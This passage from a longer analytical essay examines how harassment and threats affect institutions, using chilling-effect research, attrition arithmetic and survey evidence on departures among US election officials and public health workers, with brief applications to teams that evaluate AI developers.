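The attackers may have been trying to influence politicians' decisions, with worse candidates as a side effect. Daniele and Dipoppa (2017), in *Mafia, elections and violence against politicians*, found that attacks on Italian local politicians increased in the weeks just after elections. That timing fits an attempt to influence the winners from the start of their term better than an attempt to decide who wins.

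### Why silence is hard to measure

When fear stops someone from writing a report, the effect is harder to detect than a resignation because it leaves no record. Frederick Schauer set out the usual legal account of such chilling effects in 1978. It explains them as deterrence, in which people know that speaking might bring punishment, weigh the risk and keep quiet.

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that fear changes what people say as well as whether they speak. They shift towards what they believe others expect of them, often without deciding to. A frightened evaluator might still publish on time, but call a result "notable" instead of "alarming" and put the worst test result in an appendix. Counting only cancelled reports would not detect these changes.

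In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney says a chilling effect is stronger when people feel watched, when they are unsure what will happen to them, when the threat is aimed at them personally, and when it comes from someone powerful. Personal threats have the greatest effect, according to Chen (2026) in *Book review*, which also notes that Penney's 2025 book relies heavily on American cases. On this theory, a message that includes an evaluator's home address should have a stronger chilling effect than general abuse of "AI doomers", even if thousands of people join in the abuse.

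To measure how much threats silence people, a researcher has to know what those people would have said without the threat. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has pointed out that if researchers or courts simply believe people's own accounts, anyone can claim to have been silenced. Demanding hard proof doesn't solve the problem, because such proof often can't exist. Schauer himself thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

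Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, avoided part of the problem by using records of what people read. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks made it widely known that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use. Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched a government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", and compared their monthly traffic before and after the leaks, using data from January 2012 to August 2014 that covered 81 million page views. A group of 415 internet users rated how sensitive the topics were. Traffic dropped immediately, and its longer-term trend also changed. Citizen Lab, where Penney is a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30 percent (*Chilling Effects*, 2016), while The Intercept (2016) puts it at 20 percent.

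The study is good evidence that fear can stop people from doing something lawful, but its subjects were readers worried about surveillance, and a professional with a duty to publish may behave differently. News events such as wars also affect traffic to articles about terrorism.

The design could still work for evaluators. It needs a hostile campaign with a known starting date, and records that people kept for other reasons. If evaluation teams registered their tests in advance, researchers could count how many went unpublished before the campaign and how many after, then compare the change with that in teams nobody had attacked. They could also compare drafts with final reports to see whether the wording had softened. A six-person team publishes too little to study alone, so researchers would need to combine records from many teams.

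### What higher attrition does to an organisation

Resignations are easier to count, and their long-run effect is easy to underestimate. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year, for any reason. An organisation stops growing or shrinking when the number who leave equals the number it hires, which gives

steady staff = yearly hires ÷ attrition.

A hypothetical organisation that can find five suitable people a year would settle at 50 staff if 10 percent leave each year, but at about 28 if 18 percent leave. If everyone is equally likely to leave in any year, the higher rate cuts the average stay from 10 years to under 6.

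The decline is slow. In the first year at the higher rate, nine people leave and five arrive, so the organisation still has 46 staff. After five years it has about 36. In a study that ended after twelve months, the loss of four people might reasonably seem minor.

Higher attrition reduces the number of experienced staff by a larger proportion than the total. If it takes three years to learn to lead an evaluation, about 36 of the 50 staff would have that much experience at 10 percent attrition, but only about 15 of the 28 would at 18 percent. Hiring nine people a year instead of five would keep the total at 50 at the higher rate, but only about 28 of them would have three years' experience.

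Harassment would probably not explain all of such a change, since people also leave for better pay or because they are tired. With five suitable recruits a year, if harassment raised attrition from 10 to 12 percent, the organisation would settle at about 42 people. But harassment could also reduce hiring. With four suitable recruits a year and 18 percent attrition, the organisation would settle at only about 22.

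### When attacks backfire

Some people resist more when threatened. In the bribe-and-threat model, this is a rise in *c*, the cost of giving in. An evaluator whom a developer has attacked in public may feel that backing down would look like a confession. If suppressing the finding now costs the evaluator $60,000 instead of $40,000, the developer has to add a bribe of $30,000, instead of $10,000, to its $30,000 threat.

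An attack can also draw people to the job it targets. Dal Bó and colleagues accept that a smear or a lawsuit may backfire by suggesting that its target is honest. They think it still works as long as the public can't tell whether the accusation came from the pressure group or from a legitimate source, such as an independent newspaper. Attacks that people can easily trace to a company with a stake in the outcome should therefore be the most likely to attract sympathy and recruits.

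Penney's theory also allows for defiance. He told Hendrix that people under threat conform to the group they identify with, and that the group's norms don't have to be mild or mainstream. In a team that admires people who stand their ground, pressure might produce blunter reports.

To find out whether attacks attract recruits, researchers would need to compare the number and qualifications of applicants before and after a well-publicised attack, both at the targeted organisation and at similar ones that were not attacked. They would also need to know how many people turned down job offers, and why. To find out how attacks affect staff's resolve, they would need to follow the same people from before the attack, because a survey of those who stayed would miss those who became discouraged and left. The study should last several years, since early solidarity may not last through repeated lawsuits.

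It would also have to look at what kind of people joined. Recruits drawn by the conflict may be brave, but some may already hold a grudge against the company they are supposed to test, which would make the team's judgement less independent. In Daniele's data, the Italians who entered politics after a murder had less schooling than their predecessors, but they may well have had more courage.

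## Staff departures: the evidence from election offices

Roughly 10,000 local offices run elections in the United States. Each has a chief, often a county clerk or registrar, and most states publish a directory of their names. Researchers can therefore see when a chief has left, even if nobody recorded why. That makes these offices a good place to test whether harassment makes people leave and whether the institution does worse without them.

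### How many officials face harassment

Early in 2026 the Brennan Center emailed a survey to 8,760 local election officials, and 834 (9.5 percent) answered. Of those, 32 percent had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, compared with 38 percent a year before in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), which 858 of 8,491 officials answered. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) also reports that 14 percent had received threats, and that 65 percent of those had received one in person, most often at the office.

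Each survey has a margin of error of three percentage points, so a drop of six points is probably more than chance. But the margin covers only random sampling error, and this sample wasn't random, because nine in ten officials chose not to answer. The Brennan Center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, which corrects for too many replies from small towns but not for too many from people with a threat to report. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3 percent, if none of the officials who didn't answer had been harassed, to about 94 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is remotely likely, but narrowing the range requires assuming that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

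The bias could go in either direction. Officials who have had death threats have a reason to answer a survey about safety, but officials in the largest and most hostile places may be too busy, and supporters of President Trump may ignore a survey from an organisation that challenged his 2025 executive order on elections in court. The survey also can't reach officials who have already quit, so if harassment drives people out, the reported rate could fall because the worst-hit officials have left. Timing may also explain part of the drop, since the 2025 survey came about six months after a presidential election and the 2026 survey about nine months before the midterms.

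Other surveys give different rates. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of more than 650 officials for EVIC, an academic research centre in Oregon. Over half had been personally insulted and over a third had been harassed. A University of Missouri-St. Louis team added questions to the same survey. EVIC's *From Scarcity to Safety* reports that 30 percent of officials had experienced direct threats, about twice the Brennan Center's figure. Police records wouldn't resolve the difference, because officials told the Brennan Center in 2025 that nearly two in five threats went unreported.

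The difference between large and small jurisdictions is much clearer. In EVIC's 2022 survey, 67 percent of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, against 20 percent in those with fewer than 25,000. I trust that gap more than any of the national rates, because only a very odd pattern of replies could produce it if there were no real difference.

### Half the counties in the West

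*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a report by the elections nonprofit Issue One, counts actual departures of chief election officials in 414 counties across 11 western states between the elections of November 2020 and November 2025. Half of the counties lost at least one chief official, and 32 lost two or more. Departures occurred in 80 percent of counties where the 2020 presidential margin was five points or less, compared with 40 percent of those where it was more than 50 points.

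Some individual accounts leave little doubt about the cause. Leslie Hoffman, a Republican, resigned as recorder of Yavapai County, Arizona, after two years of heckling, threatening calls and hateful messages, during which the sheriff patrolled her house. She asked an organiser why his group went after officials who had no discretion in their jobs, and he said it was "because you're the easy mark". In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, the son of the registrar, Joe Gloria, received threats because he shares his father's name. At the worst point, police came to the registrar's house every hour.

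The totals are harder to interpret. Votebeat's *Half of Western U.S. counties have lost top election officials since 2020* attributes the departures largely to stress, threats and burnout. Issue One classifies about 76 percent of them as voluntary, but that category includes ordinary retirements, house moves and promotions. Phil McGrane, for example, left Ada County to run successfully for Idaho secretary of state. Votebeat also reports that 53 top officials left in the year after the 2024 election, compared with 55 in the year after the 2020 election. The similar totals suggest that the pressure hasn't eased, but 14 of the 53 were New Mexico clerks who had reached their term limits.

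The gap between close and lopsided counties is better evidence, because angry losers have more reason to blame the count where the result was close. Close counties also tend to have more people, and large offices lose chiefs more often anyway. But size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sixty percent of the largest counties lost a chief, compared with 45 percent of the smallest, and that 15-point difference is much smaller than the 40-point gap between close and lopsided counties. Arizona also distorts the comparison, because its counties usually split the work between two chiefs and Issue One counts a county as having turnover if either leaves. If each post had an even chance of changing hands, three-quarters of such counties would be counted. Issue One counts all 15 Arizona counties, but seven of them still have an official from before the 2020 election.

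*The High Cost of High Turnover*, a 2023 Issue One study by Van Voorhis, Minkin and colleagues, found that more than 160 chiefs had left in the same 11 states in under three years, taking over 1,800 years of combined experience with them. In the counties with new chiefs, typical experience fell from about eight years to about one. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a new chief has spent little time in the post.

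The 2023 study also compares its turnover of 40 percent with a rate of about 20 percent in state and local government jobs generally, but the 20 percent is an annual rate. At that rate, nearly half of a workforce would be gone in three years, so by this comparison election chiefs stayed longer than most public employees. The comparison also somewhat understates Issue One's case, because junior jobs that change hands every few months raise the general rate. A better baseline is the turnover of election chiefs themselves before 2020.

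### A rise that began before 2020

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, built that baseline with two political scientists. For *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) collected the names of 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions across the country. They counted a departure whenever the chief official at a November general election was different from the one four years before.

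By that measure, the share of offices that changed hands over the previous four years was 28 percent in 2004, 31 percent in 2008, 34 percent in 2020 and 39 percent in 2022. Shorman reports in *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* that an August 2025 update put the 2024 figure at 40.9 percent. Yearly attrition therefore rose from about 8 percent to about 12 percent.

Nearly half of the increase had therefore happened before anyone disputed the 2020 result. Ferrer and colleagues calculated that the old trend would have taken turnover to about 35 percent in 2022. The actual figure was four points higher, a larger gap than in any earlier cycle, when turnover ranged from 0.6 points below the trend to 2.6 above it. In 2024, turnover was 41 percent, while the trend would have reached about 36 percent. Everything that changed after 2020, including the pandemic as well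 as harassment, therefore seems to account for roughly five points, which is about one departure in eight, or some 300 offices in the data. The estimate assumes that the older causes would have kept raising turnover at the same rate, and it leaves out any harassment before 2020.

The baseline also makes Issue One's headline figure less striking. If 34 percent of chiefs leave in four years, about 41 percent leave in five. At that pre-2020 national rate, around 40 percent of the western counties would have lost their chief anyway, which leaves roughly ten of the fifty percentage points to explain.

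The Bipartisan Policy Center's interpretation has shifted as turnover has risen. Its *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* (2024) described "only a slight uptick after the 2020 election". When the update came out, Rachel Orey, who runs the centre's elections project, said that it was in line with the burnout, threats and harassment officials faced, according to OPB's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025). Both descriptions are defensible, because turnover is at its highest in at least a quarter of a century but most of it would have happened without the events of 2020.

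### Large offices and small ones

The national average combines two trends. Shorman reports that in jurisdictions with fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents, which make up 93 percent of the total, turnover climbed gradually from 27 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2024. In larger jurisdictions, it stayed around 35 percent until 2020, then jumped to 46 percent by 2022.

I think that jump is the best statistical evidence that harassment pushes people out. It came when hostility rose, in the places where hostility was worst, after 16 years with no clear trend. Gradual changes, such as ageing staff or growing paperwork, wouldn't produce a sudden break. But large offices also had to rebuild their procedures for the pandemic and deal with more public attention of every kind, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether people left because of threats or exhaustion.

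State figures do little to show whether threats drive election officials out. Turnover in Nevada, a battleground state, rose from about 40 percent to more than 60 percent, Public News Service (2024) reports. That is consistent with threats causing departures, but Nevada has only 17 election jurisdictions, so three or four resignations can move its rate by 20 points. In Texas the rate has stayed at about 40 percent since 2016, according to The Texas Tribune's *About 40% of Texas election administrators leave their job each presidential election* (2024). It had already reached 44 percent in 2008, long before the recent threats.

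Ferrer and colleagues also tried to test directly whether harassment drives officials out. They matched their turnover records to EVIC's 2023 survey, in which officials said whether they had received threats or harassment, or had heard of someone retiring because of it. Turnover was about the same in places with more reported harassment as in places with less. This is the most important evidence against the common view that harassment increases turnover, though Ferrer and colleagues present it as a counterweight to that view and don't treat it as final.

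The test has a flaw that would hide a real effect, because the survey reached whoever held the job in 2023. If a harassed chief had resigned in 2022, the answers came from a successor who might have had a few quiet months, and the county would count as having high turnover and little harassment. A county whose chief had endured years of abuse and stayed would count as having low turnover and heavy harassment. The result still makes a very large effect less likely, since one would probably have been visible despite the flaw.

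### Age, workload and pay

Age explains some of the rise in turnover. In surveys from 2004 to 2008, about 63 percent of officials were 50 or older, and by 2020 the share was 74 percent. Ferrer and colleagues found that 62 percent of officials aged 65 and over in 2020 had since left, compared with 36 percent of those between 50 and 65. At those rates, moving a tenth of the workforce from the younger group to the older one would raise turnover by 2.6 points. Ageing could plausibly account for a few points of the long increase, but only an enormous shift in age could account for all 13 points.

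An official's departure can be both a retirement and a response to harassment. Sandra Merlino, who had been clerk of Nye County, Nevada, for more than two decades, retired in 2022, before her term ended. She said that accusations of fraud and the county commission's decision to count ballots by hand had contributed. A table of causes could list her departure under age or under hostility. The effect of the accusations depends on whether she would have stayed longer without them, which can't be learned from a directory of officials.

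There is little evidence that workload drives election officials to leave, though it is a popular explanation. In *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, Ferrer used voter records from 2014 to 2020 to count the election days each official ran. The average was between 2.2 and 2.5 a year. Officials who ran more elections were no more likely to leave, and neither were those whose number of elections had recently gone up. The result held across several ways of counting. But the study stops before the period in dispute, and it doesn't measure time spent on records requests, new laws or calls from people who think the voting machines are rigged.

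Michigan Public (2024) reports that local election officials have long complained about low pay, thin resources and constantly changing laws. The typical official is a woman in her mid-50s who earns just over $50,000. Low pay could easily explain why turnover is high, but it would explain why turnover rose only if pay had fallen relative to other jobs these officials could get, or if the job had become harder for the same money. The second seems likely, and harassment would be one reason the job became harder.

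The Missouri team studied safety and resources together. Officials with safety concerns were more likely to say they intended to leave, and those with enough money to run an election and educate voters were less likely to. Differences in job satisfaction accounted for more than half of both effects. Officials with a strong commitment to public service reacted more strongly to safety concerns than others did, which is worrying because they are the people an office would most want to keep. But the study measured intentions, and officials who say they want to leave may stay for years.

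Gronke and colleagues found that 14 percent of officials had considered leaving over safety concerns, and that nearly half knew a colleague who had left for that reason. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because election chiefs in a state mostly know each other and dozens of them can report the same well-known resignation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of threats, which would take data on the same officials from before and after they were threatened. EVIC ran seven waves of its survey between 2018 and 2025, with questions on threats and retirement plans, so much of the data may already exist. The analysis would have to match each departure to an individual respondent, because matching by county would bring back the problem with the 2023 comparison.

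The evidence so far suggests that harassment caused some departures, mostly in large and closely contested places, and probably accounts for a modest part of the national total.

### Whether elections got worse

Someone always replaces a departing chief, so an election office doesn't shrink like the evaluation team in the staffing calculation, but it can lose experience. The share of chiefs with at least six years in the job fell from 60 percent in 2006 to 53 percent in 2022, and then to 47 percent, according to Shorman.

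Many of the replacements already had experience in elections. Ferrer and colleagues found that the average new chief had worked in elections for more than eight years, often as a deputy in the same office. In large jurisdictions, where recent departures were most frequent, the average was 11 years. Some officials who leave also take election jobs elsewhere. Tommy Gong left his post in San Luis Obispo County, California, in 2021, after party activists demanded an audit and someone at a public meeting suggested that he might belong to the Chinese Communist Party. Four years later, Lane County, Oregon, hired him to run its elections. In its tally of lost years, Issue One counts all of an official's experience as lost after a move like this, even though the new county gains it.

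The evidence on performance is thinner. In a preliminary analysis, Ferrer and colleagues found no discernible fall in voter turnout in places that had changed chiefs. That is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but turnout can miss other problems. Most people will still vote if the queue is an hour longer or the results come out two days late, and a misprinted ballot may not reduce turnout at all.

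There is reason to expect staff departures to have some effect. *Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks* (2025) accepts that losing one person may matter little to a given election, but cites research showing that organisations performed better when their election staff were more knowledgeable and motivated. In *To Elect or Appoint?*, Ferrer (2025) found that turnout was one to two points higher and waits were shorter under appointed officials than under elected ones. That study compares ways of choosing a chief and doesn't measure experience, but it suggests that who holds the post makes a measurable difference.

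Pinal County, Arizona, is the kind of case that makes people worry about turnover. Its elections director left in January 2021, after more than five years, for a job with the state of Nevada. In August 2022, days after a programming error led to misprinted ballots, the county announced that her successor no longer worked there. The county's certified results that November also contained errors, under a replacement who had been county recorder for nearly ten years. The next director resigned in mid-2023, complaining of intimidation and ridicule. The county then gave the job to its recorder, who ran the 2024 election without major problems. Frequent changes of director may well have contributed to the mistakes, but the November 2022 errors happened under an experienced official.

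Van Voorhis and colleagues point out that partisans may mistake a new official's innocent error for deliberate fraud.

The 2024 presidential election was the obvious test of the effect of departures, because about two in five offices had changed chiefs since 2020. Gronke and colleagues describe it as relatively uneventful, with rapid and clear results. Widespread failure would have been hard to miss, so the strongest predictions of collapse were wrong. Because the result was clear, however, fewer people had a reason to look for errors, and a closer result might have exposed problems that nobody noticed. It is too early to judge the November 2026 midterms, because detailed figures on rejected ballots and staffing usually take months to appear.

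Election offices coped partly because they had deputies to promote, written procedures and, in 43 states, statewide training. Even so, only 32 percent had a succession plan.

Harassment also changed how officials who stayed did their jobs. In the 2024 EVIC survey, 30 percent reported reducing contact with the public in response to threats and harassment, and 42 percent reported changing policies or procedures. Some of those changes may be sensible, such as locking a door or having a second person in the room when ballots arrive. Reducing contact with voters is more harmful, because an official who stops attending public meetings can't correct the rumours that start there.

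Who replaces an election official may matter more than the experience lost. In Shasta County, California, Cathy Darling Allen retired in 2024 after nearly 20 years as clerk because she had heart failure and the job made it hard to follow her doctors' advice to avoid stress. Her successor resigned within a year, also for his health. The county's board of supervisors then appointed Clint Curtis, who, according to Issue One, has embraced fringe theories associated with the movement that denies the 2020 election result. A count of departures would include both vacancies but would not show who filled them.

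## Illness, morale and lost authority: the evidence from public health

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American public health officials stayed in their jobs but fell ill or lost the legal power to act. A count of departures misses these officials. Repeated surveys of the workforce in those years make it possible to examine how much of the damage harassment caused.

### Departures in the first year

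The most cited study is *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), by Ward, Stone and colleagues, which combines a survey with news reports. NACCHO, the association of local health departments, sent the survey to all 2,430 departments on its list between October 2020 and February 2021, and 583 (24 percent) answered. Of those, 335 (57 percent) reported harassment since March 2020. A third said their leaders had faced a backlash on social media. Nine percent reported direct threats to a leader's safety or family, 7 percent doxxing, and 2 percent demonstrations at a leader's home or another private place.

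The study also counts 1,499 experiences of harassment. This is the number of boxes people ticked in a survey that listed ten forms of harassment and asked whether each had targeted the department, its leaders or other staff. A director would have ticked the same box once whether they had received one abusive email or a thousand, so the number of incidents was probably much higher.

To count departures, Ward and colleagues started from a list that journalists at Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press had compiled, then searched for more. They found 222 state and local health officials who left between March 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and 24 left in other ways. There were reports of harassment in 80 cases (36 percent).

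Those 80 officials faced harassment, but they didn't necessarily leave because of it. In the survey, 43 percent of departments said that their leaders had been targets, so if harassment had no effect on who left, about 43 percent of the departing officials should have been targets too. The actual figure is 36 percent. That doesn't mean harassment made people stay, because journalists miss abuse that officials never mention, while survey respondents were asked about it directly. But we can't conclude from this comparison that harassment pushed anyone out. Testing that would require departure rates for officials who had faced harassment and officials who had not, measured in the same way. It would also help to know how many officials left in a normal year. The 222 departures amount to about 9 percent of some 2,500 departments in eleven months, which is close to the usual yearly attrition among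 election chiefs.

The news reports are also poor evidence that officials withstand threats. Only ten of the 30 officials in them who received direct threats left, but the sample contains too many people who faced harassment and stayed. An official who keeps the job is rarely news unless something else has happened, and harassment featured in 32 of the 34 cases where an official might have left and didn't.

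One survey question did cover causes. Twenty-five departments, or about one in 23, reported that a total of 32 leaders had resigned, or been reassigned or fired, specifically because of political conflict or pressure over the COVID-19 response. Some of these were dismissals, which are closer to retaliation than to harassment by strangers. Ward and colleagues warn that blaming departures mainly on threats to safety may be an oversimplification.

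CIDRAP News' *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic* says a University of Delaware study found that a third of public health leaders left because of threats, which would be more than 800 people. The dates match those in Ward and colleagues' study, so the claim may well be a garbled version of their 36 percent, which was a share of the leaders who left, not of all leaders.

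Individual accounts show why it is hard to attribute a resignation to a single cause. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) attributed 28 resignations described in 50 newspaper articles to harassment. One director resigned to protect her children, but she had also received a promising offer of a nursing job. Another official, who worked 10 to 12 hours a day for 90 days in a row, said she could handle the hours, but not with harassment on top. Harassment seems to have been decisive for her, though it might not have been if her workload had been lighter.

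Ward and colleagues report that several states, including Colorado, Washington and Montana, responded to the departures by putting multiple counties under a single health official.

### The people who stayed

In spring 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, surveyed 26,174 state and local health workers about their mental health. Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation*. Among those who completed the relevant questions, 37 percent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 31 percent had symptoms of depression, 30 percent had symptoms of anxiety, and 8 percent had had suicidal thoughts.

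| Experience since March 2020 | Share of workers | PTSD symptoms among them | PTSD symptoms among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of work | 23% | 59% | 30% |
| Received job-related threats | 12% | 62% | 33% |
| Felt overwhelmed by workload or by balancing work and family | 72% | 45% | 15% |
| Could not take time off | 39% | 52% | 28% |

Workers who had felt harassed were about twice as likely to have PTSD symptoms as those who had not. Feeling overwhelmed was much more common, and workers who felt that way were three times as likely to have symptoms as those who didn't. Overall, 37 percent of workers had PTSD symptoms. If harassment and feeling overwhelmed fully caused these differences, harassment would account for about 7 of those 37 percentage points and feeling overwhelmed for about 22. These are rough upper limits, and they overlap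 because many people had both problems. Feeling overwhelmed can also be a symptom of illness rather than a cause. Long working hours are less likely to be a result of illness, and they show a similar pattern. Among people who worked more than 60 hours a week, 54 percent had PTSD symptoms, twice the rate among those who worked 40 or fewer.

As with the election surveys, respondents may not be typical, because professional associations emailed a link to their members and asked supervisors to pass it on. Respondents also reported their symptoms and experiences at the same time, and someone who is already ill may remember hostile calls more vividly.

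*Workplace Violence and the Mental Health of Public Health Workers During COVID-19* (2022) used a survey of health workers from the same spring and allowed for illness, bereavement and other sources of stress. Workplace violence was still associated with a 31 percent higher risk of PTSD symptoms and a 26 percent higher risk of suicidal thoughts, according to *1 in 3 U.S. Public Health Workers Feels Threatened During Pandemic*, a summary on the website of OrthoAtlanta, a medical practice. "Violence" here includes stigma as well as threats and bullying, so the 31 percent isn't strictly comparable with the doubling in the table. Still, the much smaller figure suggests that other strains explain a good part, but not all, of the raw difference.

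A second CDC survey, of 26,069 workers in March 2022, found PTSD symptoms in 28 percent, down nine percentage points from the year before. *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* reports that the rate was still 48 percent among those who had felt harassed and 53 percent among those who had received threats.

In *The Role of Harassment in the Mental Well-being*, NACCHO researchers McCall, Alford and colleagues (2022) analyzed local staff's responses to PH WINS, a nationally representative survey that 44,732 state and local health workers answered in 2021. More than 15 percent of local staff had experienced harassment. Those who had rated their mental health lower than their colleagues did, and more of them intended to leave. NACCHO (2022) announced that many were leaving public health altogether, but the survey, like the Missouri study of election officials, measured plans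 and not departures.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Ward and colleagues cite a study of federal employees in which intimidation, on top of other mistreatment, made people 1.8 times as likely to intend to resign. In PH WINS, 30 percent of all staff were considering leaving for reasons other than retirement. If 15 percent of staff had faced harassment and the same ratio applied, about 48 percent of them would have been considering leaving, compared with 27 percent of the rest. Harassment would then explain about three of the 30 points, a modest effect on the whole workforce but a serious one on the people harassed.

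### Overwork and low pay

Many health workers might have become ill and wanted to leave even without harassment. The pandemic exhausted them, and their pay was poor before it began.

The best evidence that harassment was not the main reason staff wanted to leave comes from comparing the 2017 and 2021 rounds of the Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey (PH WINS). *Turnover, COVID-19, and Reasons for Leaving and Staying Within Governmental Public Health*, by Leider, Shah and colleagues, found that 28 percent of staff were considering leaving in 2017, before the pandemic, and 30 percent in 2021, a rise small enough to be chance. If harassment were the main reason, the share should have risen much more. However, the 2021 survey missed everyone who had already quit, and the response rate had fallen from 47 to 32 percent.

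Workload also mattered. Thirty percent of staff who spent less than a quarter of their time on COVID-19 were considering leaving, compared with 39 percent of those who spent at least three-quarters, but not all, of their time on it. Among people considering leaving, half cited pay, 41 percent overload or burnout, and 37 percent stress. This ranking is limited evidence about the role of harassment, because Leider and colleagues did not include harassment among the reasons they tabulated, and someone worn down by hate mail would probably have chosen stress or burnout.

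Senior staff provide a better test of whether harassment drives people out, because they received far more abuse. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity that helps run PH WINS, reports that 41 percent of executives had felt bullied, threatened or harassed by outsiders, compared with 16 percent of the whole workforce. If harassment were the cause, executives' plans should have changed the most. The share considering leaving did rise more among executives, from 26 to 31 percent, than among staff who supervised nobody, from 29 to 30 percent. But it rose even more among managers, from 26 to 34 percent, although they faced less harassment than executives. The share of executives who planned either to leave or to retire was 48 percent in both years. These figures therefore give the harassment explanation only limited support.

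Harassment has declined since then. *When Protecting the Public's Health Turns into Threats Against Public Health* (Davis, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven in ten local departments faced harassment between March 2020 and September 2022, and three in ten in 2023. The first period is more than twice as long, which accounts for some of the drop. *Burnout, Belonging, and Mental Well-Being* (McCall, Perkins and Alford, 2026) reports that the local workforce has also grown again after more than a decade of decline. But in the de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check Infographic* (2026), 35 percent of staff said their burnout was getting worse, so burnout has other causes as well.

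Overwork and pay therefore explain most of the wish to leave and probably most of the illness, but not why people who had faced harassment were still worse off after researchers controlled for other stresses.

### Emergency powers

CIDRAP News reports that at least 25 states passed laws limiting what health authorities can do in an emergency. These laws may have reduced oversight capacity more than the departures did, because a department can replace a director who leaves, but the new director still has the weaker powers.

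Legislators had legitimate reasons to act. Unelected officials had closed businesses and churches, sometimes for months, and it is a legislature's job to decide how much power to delegate. Changing the law after a public debate is accountability, even if the new law is unwise. The Delaware researchers think these laws are unwise because they could prevent measures that work.

Anger about closures and mandates was probably a cause of both the harassment and the new laws. NACCHO (2024) reports that local health leaders in 2022 focus groups blamed most of the harassment on people who saw mask and vaccine rules as violations of their freedom. Participants also described threats to cut off their departments' funding. The newspaper articles that Glenn and colleagues studied also included 11 cases of authorities firing health officials and 13 of politicians criticising them.

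Polling also supports this. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* (Topazian, McGinty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a representative panel of Americans who were asked how far it was justified to harass or to threaten health officials "when they close businesses to slow transmission". Between November 2020 and summer 2021, the share who answered "a moderate amount" or more rose from 20 to 25 percent for harassment and from 15 to 21 percent for threats. The later figures come from 1,086 people.

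The question didn't define harassment, so some people may have been thinking only of angry emails. The figure for threats is less open to this doubt. In November 2020, 193 of the 218 people who approved of harassing health officials also approved of harassing politicians who "fail to do what's best for America", which suggests general anger at government. People on low incomes, whom the closures hit hard, were more likely to approve than those on middle incomes. Republicans and Democrats didn't differ at first, but by summer 2021, 34 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats thought harassment justified. Support for threats also rose from 7 to 15 percent among people who trusted science a lot, so distrust of science can't be the whole explanation.

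Harassment could still have contributed to the loss of powers. A frightened health officer may decide not to testify against a bill, and a vacant post leaves nobody to do it. To measure this, researchers would have to compare states with similar politics and closures but different amounts of harassment. Until someone does, a common cause is the better explanation.

Harassment is one way that anger over policy reaches officials, so the two aren't really competing explanations for why officials leave. Kris Ehresmann, a senior health official in Minnesota, received daily hate mail and threats after the pandemic began, and more when vaccines arrived. She retired early in 2022. CIDRAP News reports that she had already been thinking about retiring, but the threats eventually pushed her to do it. The dispute over masks and vaccines may have led to the threats, but she might have stayed longer if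 people had argued with her civilly.

### The shooting at CDC headquarters

On 8 August 2025 a gunman fired more than 500 rounds at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta. He killed a police officer, David Rose, and then himself. No CDC employee was injured. Investigators found a document at the gunman's home expressing his discontent with COVID-19 vaccines, according to *HHS Secretary Kennedy attends CDC event for anniversary of Atlanta shooting* (Silva, Gregory and McCray, 2026).

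The CDC has lost many staff, but most left before the attack. Officials said in June 2025 that about 3,000 people, nearly a quarter of the workforce, had left since January through layoffs, firings and incentives to leave, Government Executive (2025) reports. Federal personnel data show that the workforce fell from 12,934 in January 2025 to 9,453 in March 2026, a loss of 3,481, which suggests a loss of only about 500 in the nine months after June. Within two weeks of the shooting, staff were also dealing with more than 600 job cuts, according to CBS News' *CDC staff reel from shooting, harassment, vaccine panel and mass layoffs*. The figures come from different counts, and the agency took some people back, so they could miss some resignations over the shooting, but a mass exodus is unlikely.

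For *Changes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, Johnson, Harduar Morano and colleagues (2026) surveyed 624 current and former CDC workers between February and April 2026. Of those who had left voluntarily, 95 percent said they did so mostly or entirely because of the administration's changes. The survey spread by word of mouth and through staff and alumni groups, so it probably attracted the most unhappy people. It also can't fully separate the effect of the shooting from that of the changes, because people angry about the administration's response to the attack might have counted that response as one of the changes. The health department says the cuts closed wasteful and duplicative programmes in a "bloated bureaucracy", according to KFF Health News' *Demoralized CDC Workforce Reels From Year of Firings*.

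Goodman interviewed seven current and former staff for *One year after shooting, CDC workers say they still feel like targets* and found direct evidence of harm to individuals. One man who was trapped outside during the shooting left his job after more than 15 years because of the trauma. An official was still in counselling for PTSD a year later.

Staff worked from home at first. The agency asked them to return in mid-September 2025, when dozens of bullet holes were still visible. Goodman's interviewees said many leaders had since received permission to work from home, while lower-level staff had to come in. The remaining repairs were due to finish at the end of September 2026.

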